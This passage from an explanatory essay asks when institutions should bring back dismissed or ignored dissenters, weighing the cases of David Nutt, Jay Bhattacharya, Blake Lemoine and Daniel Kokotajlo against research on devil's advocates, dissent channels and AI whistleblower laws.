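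But the share of those cases attributable to severe cannabis problems, if cannabis is a cause, rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. That is an increase from about 2.0 to 5.5 cases per 100,000, while cases from other causes fell from about 51.5 to 47.8. Harm from cannabis can therefore grow while the total stays steady, so Nutt's argument from the overall trend was weak. Diagnoses of unspecified psychosis also rose by 60%. His comparison with tobacco held up better. Even people who had needed hospital care for cannabis were only about three times as likely as others to develop schizophrenia, though heavy users may differ in other ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for.

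In 2010 Nutt published a ranking of drugs by overall harm, with alcohol first at 72 out of 100, ahead of heroin at 55. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, call such rankings fundamentally flawed, partly because a drug's harms depend on the laws that govern it. A committee would have gained from hearing both views. In November 2010 the government refused a request to reconsider its drug classification in light of the ranking, saying that the criminal justice system needed stability (Parallel Parliament, 2010).

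Nutt did not return to the council, but the government fixed part of the process without him. MPs obtained and published accounts from Nutt, Johnson and two chief scientific advisers, according to UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009). Jones notes in *Scientific Advice and Government* that Johnson did not apologise but promised to give the council written reasons if he rejected its advice again. That promise was useful whether or not Nutt was right about cannabis.

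### Jay Bhattacharya

Jay Bhattacharya worked at Stanford, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research, could reject his ideas but not sack him. In October 2020 he, Martin Kulldorff and Sunetra Gupta published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed that people at low risk from Covid-19 should live normally and build up immunity through infection, while governments protected those at high risk. Four days later the NIH's director, Francis Collins, called them "three fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a quick and devastating published rebuttal, according to RealClearInvestigations' *The Covid-Era Smearing and Resurrection of Trump NIH Appointee Dr. Jay Bhattacharya* (2025).

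In 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job. For part of 2026 he also ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

He told Reason that events had vindicated the declaration, and that he had never proposed letting the virus spread unchecked. His case is strongest on the harm done by restrictions. Long school closures set many children back, and in 2023 Collins himself said that officials had given too little weight to the disruption of people's lives. Britain's public inquiry also criticised the lack of dissent among government scientists. According to GB News' *'Draconian' lockdowns could have been avoided entirely, damning Covid inquiry report finds*, the inquiry warned that the main advisory group's narrow membership might have led to groupthink.

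But the inquiry also concluded that Britain should have locked down earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the declaration. UnHerd (2025) calls that conclusion predetermined and complains that the inquiry ignored peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* notes that Britain's statistics regulator later wrote to the inquiry about how it had presented its modelling. The inquiry therefore doesn't settle the matter, but supporters of the declaration can't fairly cite its remarks on groupthink while leaving out its view of lockdowns.

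Vaccines are the most important evidence against the declaration. Americans outside trials first got them in December 2020, so delaying an infection by a few months could save an older person's life. Immunity from infection also did not prevent reinfection with later variants. Supporters answer that focused protection would have sheltered older people until the vaccines came, and they point to Sweden, which had lighter restrictions and fewer excess deaths over the whole pandemic than most of Europe. Critics reply that Sweden had many more Covid deaths per person in 2020 than Norway or Finland. No large country carried out the declaration's plan in full, so nobody can judge whether its main claim was right.

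Bhattacharya's record also includes a March 2020 Wall Street Journal article in which he and a colleague suggested that the virus might be far less deadly than people feared. They contrasted an epidemic that killed 20,000 or 40,000 Americans with one that killed two million, and more than a million died. The article was conditional and called for better data, so it wasn't simply a failed forecast, but it should be considered along with his successes.

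When Collins asked for a takedown of Bhattacharya's plan, other scientists had reason to keep quiet, because Collins controlled much of the country's funding for medical research. Science-Based Medicine argues that "fringe" is a mild insult, that the public knows about it only because of a freedom-of-information request, and that Bhattacharya never answered Collins's objections. Those are reasonable points about whether the insult was unfair, but they don't address Collins's power over funding.

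A hearing would have had little downside, as one county in California found. Matt Willis, the public health officer for Marin County, met monthly with researchers close to Bhattacharya who questioned restrictions and vaccine mandates. Willis says in *The test of open dialogue* that these meetings helped his community balance the different harms of the pandemic. He held them without accepting the declaration, which he considered ethically and practically difficult.

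Trusting someone to run the NIH requires much more evidence. If Bhattacharya was right about school closures, that would be only weak evidence that he can judge which cancer research to fund, and the previous director's insult to him is no evidence of it. Willis suggests judging him by whether he now protects scientists who disagree with him, which is relevant to the job. Willis thinks the early signs are bad, because the administration has removed most opportunities for public comment at the health department. Not all of that was Bhattacharya's decision, so a fair assessment would look at how he treats dissent within his own agency.

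### Blake Lemoine

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings or experiences. Google dismissed him that July. It called the claim "wholly unfounded" and said it had discussed the question with him at length. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*, the reason it gave for the dismissal was persistent breaches of employment and data security policies, which can be grounds for dismissal whether or not LaMDA was sentient.

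Lemoine's main reason for believing LaMDA was sentient was that over six months it had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what rights it had (Cabral, 2022, *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*). Nearly all AI researchers rejected his claim, according to Kahn (2022) in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. In Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the researcher Margaret Mitchell, who had herself lost her job at Google, explains that such systems model how people express their intentions in text.

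If she is right, a chatbot trained on human writing might talk consistently about its rights whether or not it was sentient. The likelihood ratio of Lemoine's evidence is then close to 1, and six more months of similar conversations would hardly change it.

In 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on *model welfare*, the possibility that an AI system's own experiences might matter morally, and let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. It cited scientific uncertainty and argued that easy precautions were sensible, but did not claim that its models or LaMDA were sentient. Most specialists remain unpersuaded that AI systems are sentient. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Prospect that people who identify consciousness with language and intelligence are more likely to see it where it doesn't exist.

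Nobody has established that the chatbot Lemoine talked to was conscious, so he can't be counted as right, even for the wrong reasons. He can claim credit for treating the question as serious before the companies did so publicly. That might justify hearing him again if he had new evidence, but not letting him judge whether a machine is conscious. He might also be useful to a company studying how its products affect users, which could learn how an experienced engineer came to believe, by talking to a chatbot, that it had an inner life.

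### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI by choice in 2024, saying he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. The terms on which people left, however, were unfair. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), described an exit agreement that barred former staff from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned.

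Kokotajlo refused, though he thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then began contacting former employees to release them from the agreement. A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out, so the change was right regardless of what Kokotajlo believed about AI.

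His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere but little evidence that he was accurate, since a sincere person with bad forecasts would also have refused. He told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks. "Fairly close" has no date, so nobody can score it. OpenAI's failure to act on its own warning signs in 2026 supports his claim that it wasn't ready, though it doesn't show that AGI was near.

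Kokotajlo has since become more influential outside the company than he was inside it. In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. That influence doesn't show that his forecasts are accurate, and the scenario's record is mixed. But he and his colleagues publish dated forecasts, grade them and explain their errors, which is most of what an institution should ask of someone it pays for forecasts.

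There is also a case for giving him access to internal data. His group sharply revised its view in November 2026 after METR's investigators saw such data at Anthropic, so lack of access probably made its earlier forecasts worse. A company could put him on a review team for a few months, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, without giving him back his old job or control over its research.

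### Why real dissent is hard to replace

If a dismissed adviser is awkward to work with, an institution may prefer to appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against the majority. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues ran an experiment with small groups that compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Participants produced more and better solutions to a problem when a group member really disagreed than when someone was assigned to disagree. The devil's advocate was less effective even when the others knew that she believed what she was saying.

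Listeners may think harder when someone accepts being unpopular for holding a view than when the organiser has asked someone to argue it. This finding supports bringing back a real dissenter, who can be useful in this way even when wrong. But it comes from short laboratory discussions, and the researchers measured solutions, not forecast accuracy. A dissenter with a grievance can also keep colleagues arguing about the past for months.

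After the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review unit to act as a permanent devil's advocate against its own assessments. Before the war, the agency had been convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles. A junior officer wrote that Egypt's supposed exercise could be cover for an invasion, but his superior did not pass the report on. The new unit's officers could send papers directly to senior commanders and political leaders, so a superior could not block a report in the same way.

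The unit still existed in October 2023 but did not prevent Hamas from surprising the Israeli military. That one failure doesn't show the unit was useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it may have prevented. But readers know its officers would write an opposing paper whatever the evidence was, so they learn almost nothing from the paper's existence. The unit's papers would be more informative if the officers also stated how likely they thought the opposing view was, and were free to write that they agreed with the majority.

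The US State Department instead has a dissent channel for real dissenters. Since 1971, diplomats have been able to use it to send policy disagreements to senior officials, who must reply. The department's rules forbid retaliation, but the channel's early history was discouraging. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded his staff's protest at American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The White House kept supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post.

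In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August. It collapsed on 15 August. The warning did not prevent a chaotic evacuation, but it left a dated, signed record. Officials can search a file of such records for people who were right before anyone knew the outcome, and count how many other dissenters were wrong.

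### Protection for staff at AI companies

A dissent channel is for disagreements about policy, whereas whistleblower laws usually protect people who report danger or lawbreaking. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees argued in an open letter that whistleblower protections leave a gap, because many of the risks they worry about don't involve breaking the law.

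California partly filled the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

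The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general laws. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027 would not qualify, because it doesn't report a specific danger. Lemoine's claim that a chatbot had feelings would not have qualified either, because it wasn't about a catastrophe.

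The European Union scheduled its whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

These anti-retaliation laws govern how employers treat people, so they can fully protect an employee who had reasonable grounds for a concern but was wrong about the danger. That is a strength, since staff can't be certain when they first report something. But it also means that winning a retaliation case is no evidence that someone forecasts well.

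A company can do more than the law requires by promising not to enforce agreements that silence former staff, and by letting employees record dated forecasts that their managers can't edit. If an employee later leaves in anger, both sides can then refer to the recorded forecasts instead of relying on memory.

### How reinstatement goes wrong

New leaders may reward people who supported them and describe the reward as vindication. Undark's *Amid Turbulence, the NIH’s Jay Bhattacharya Era Begins* (2025) describes a party for Bhattacharya in Washington soon after his confirmation. Most of the guests were citizen activists rather than scientists, including a photographer known for criticizing pandemic policy. Political support doesn't discredit a scientist, and a party can't show why the president chose him. An outsider can learn more by asking what happened to people who criticized pandemic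 policy as he did but opposed the new administration.

Choosing only among supporters also wastes talent. Suppose 20 people gave the same correct warning and five of them are loyal to the new leaders. If ability follows a bell curve and is unrelated to loyalty, the best of the 20 will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the five only 1.2.

Institutions also promote people outside the field where they succeeded, much as investors trusted Meredith Whitney on municipal debt because she had been right about a bank. Insiders at AI companies can get the same treatment. The linguist Emily Bender complained to Prospect about how the news was deciding who counted as an expert on AI, and said that many kinds of expertise were needed. Before appointing someone, the institution can list the ten most important decisions they would make in the first year and mark those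 that resemble something they have got right. If only two do, it should offer a smaller role covering those two.

Institutions also tend not to examine the majority who were wrong. Bringing back one dissenter is visible, but the people who rejected the warning usually keep their posts, as does the manager who didn't pass it on. After Nutt's dismissal, the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) argued that it had exposed flaws in the advisory system and called for a code of conduct for ministers.

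An institution can examine the majority without punishing it. Some people will have rejected the warning for good reasons and been unlucky, like the mechanic whose worn belt lasted the winter. Others will have agreed with the dissenter in private and said nothing, which is worse for the institution than an honest mistake.

The reinstated person should give evidence to this review but not run it. In July 2026 Bhattacharya, then acting director of the CDC, accused Anthony Fauci of abusing his power during the pandemic (CBS News, *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"*, 2026). Fauci was the official to whom Collins had sent the email about fringe epidemiologists. Bhattacharya may be right, but he has a personal stake in the answer, as do the officials who rejected his advice. The review needs people from outside both groups, who should start with what each official wrote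 before the outcome was known.
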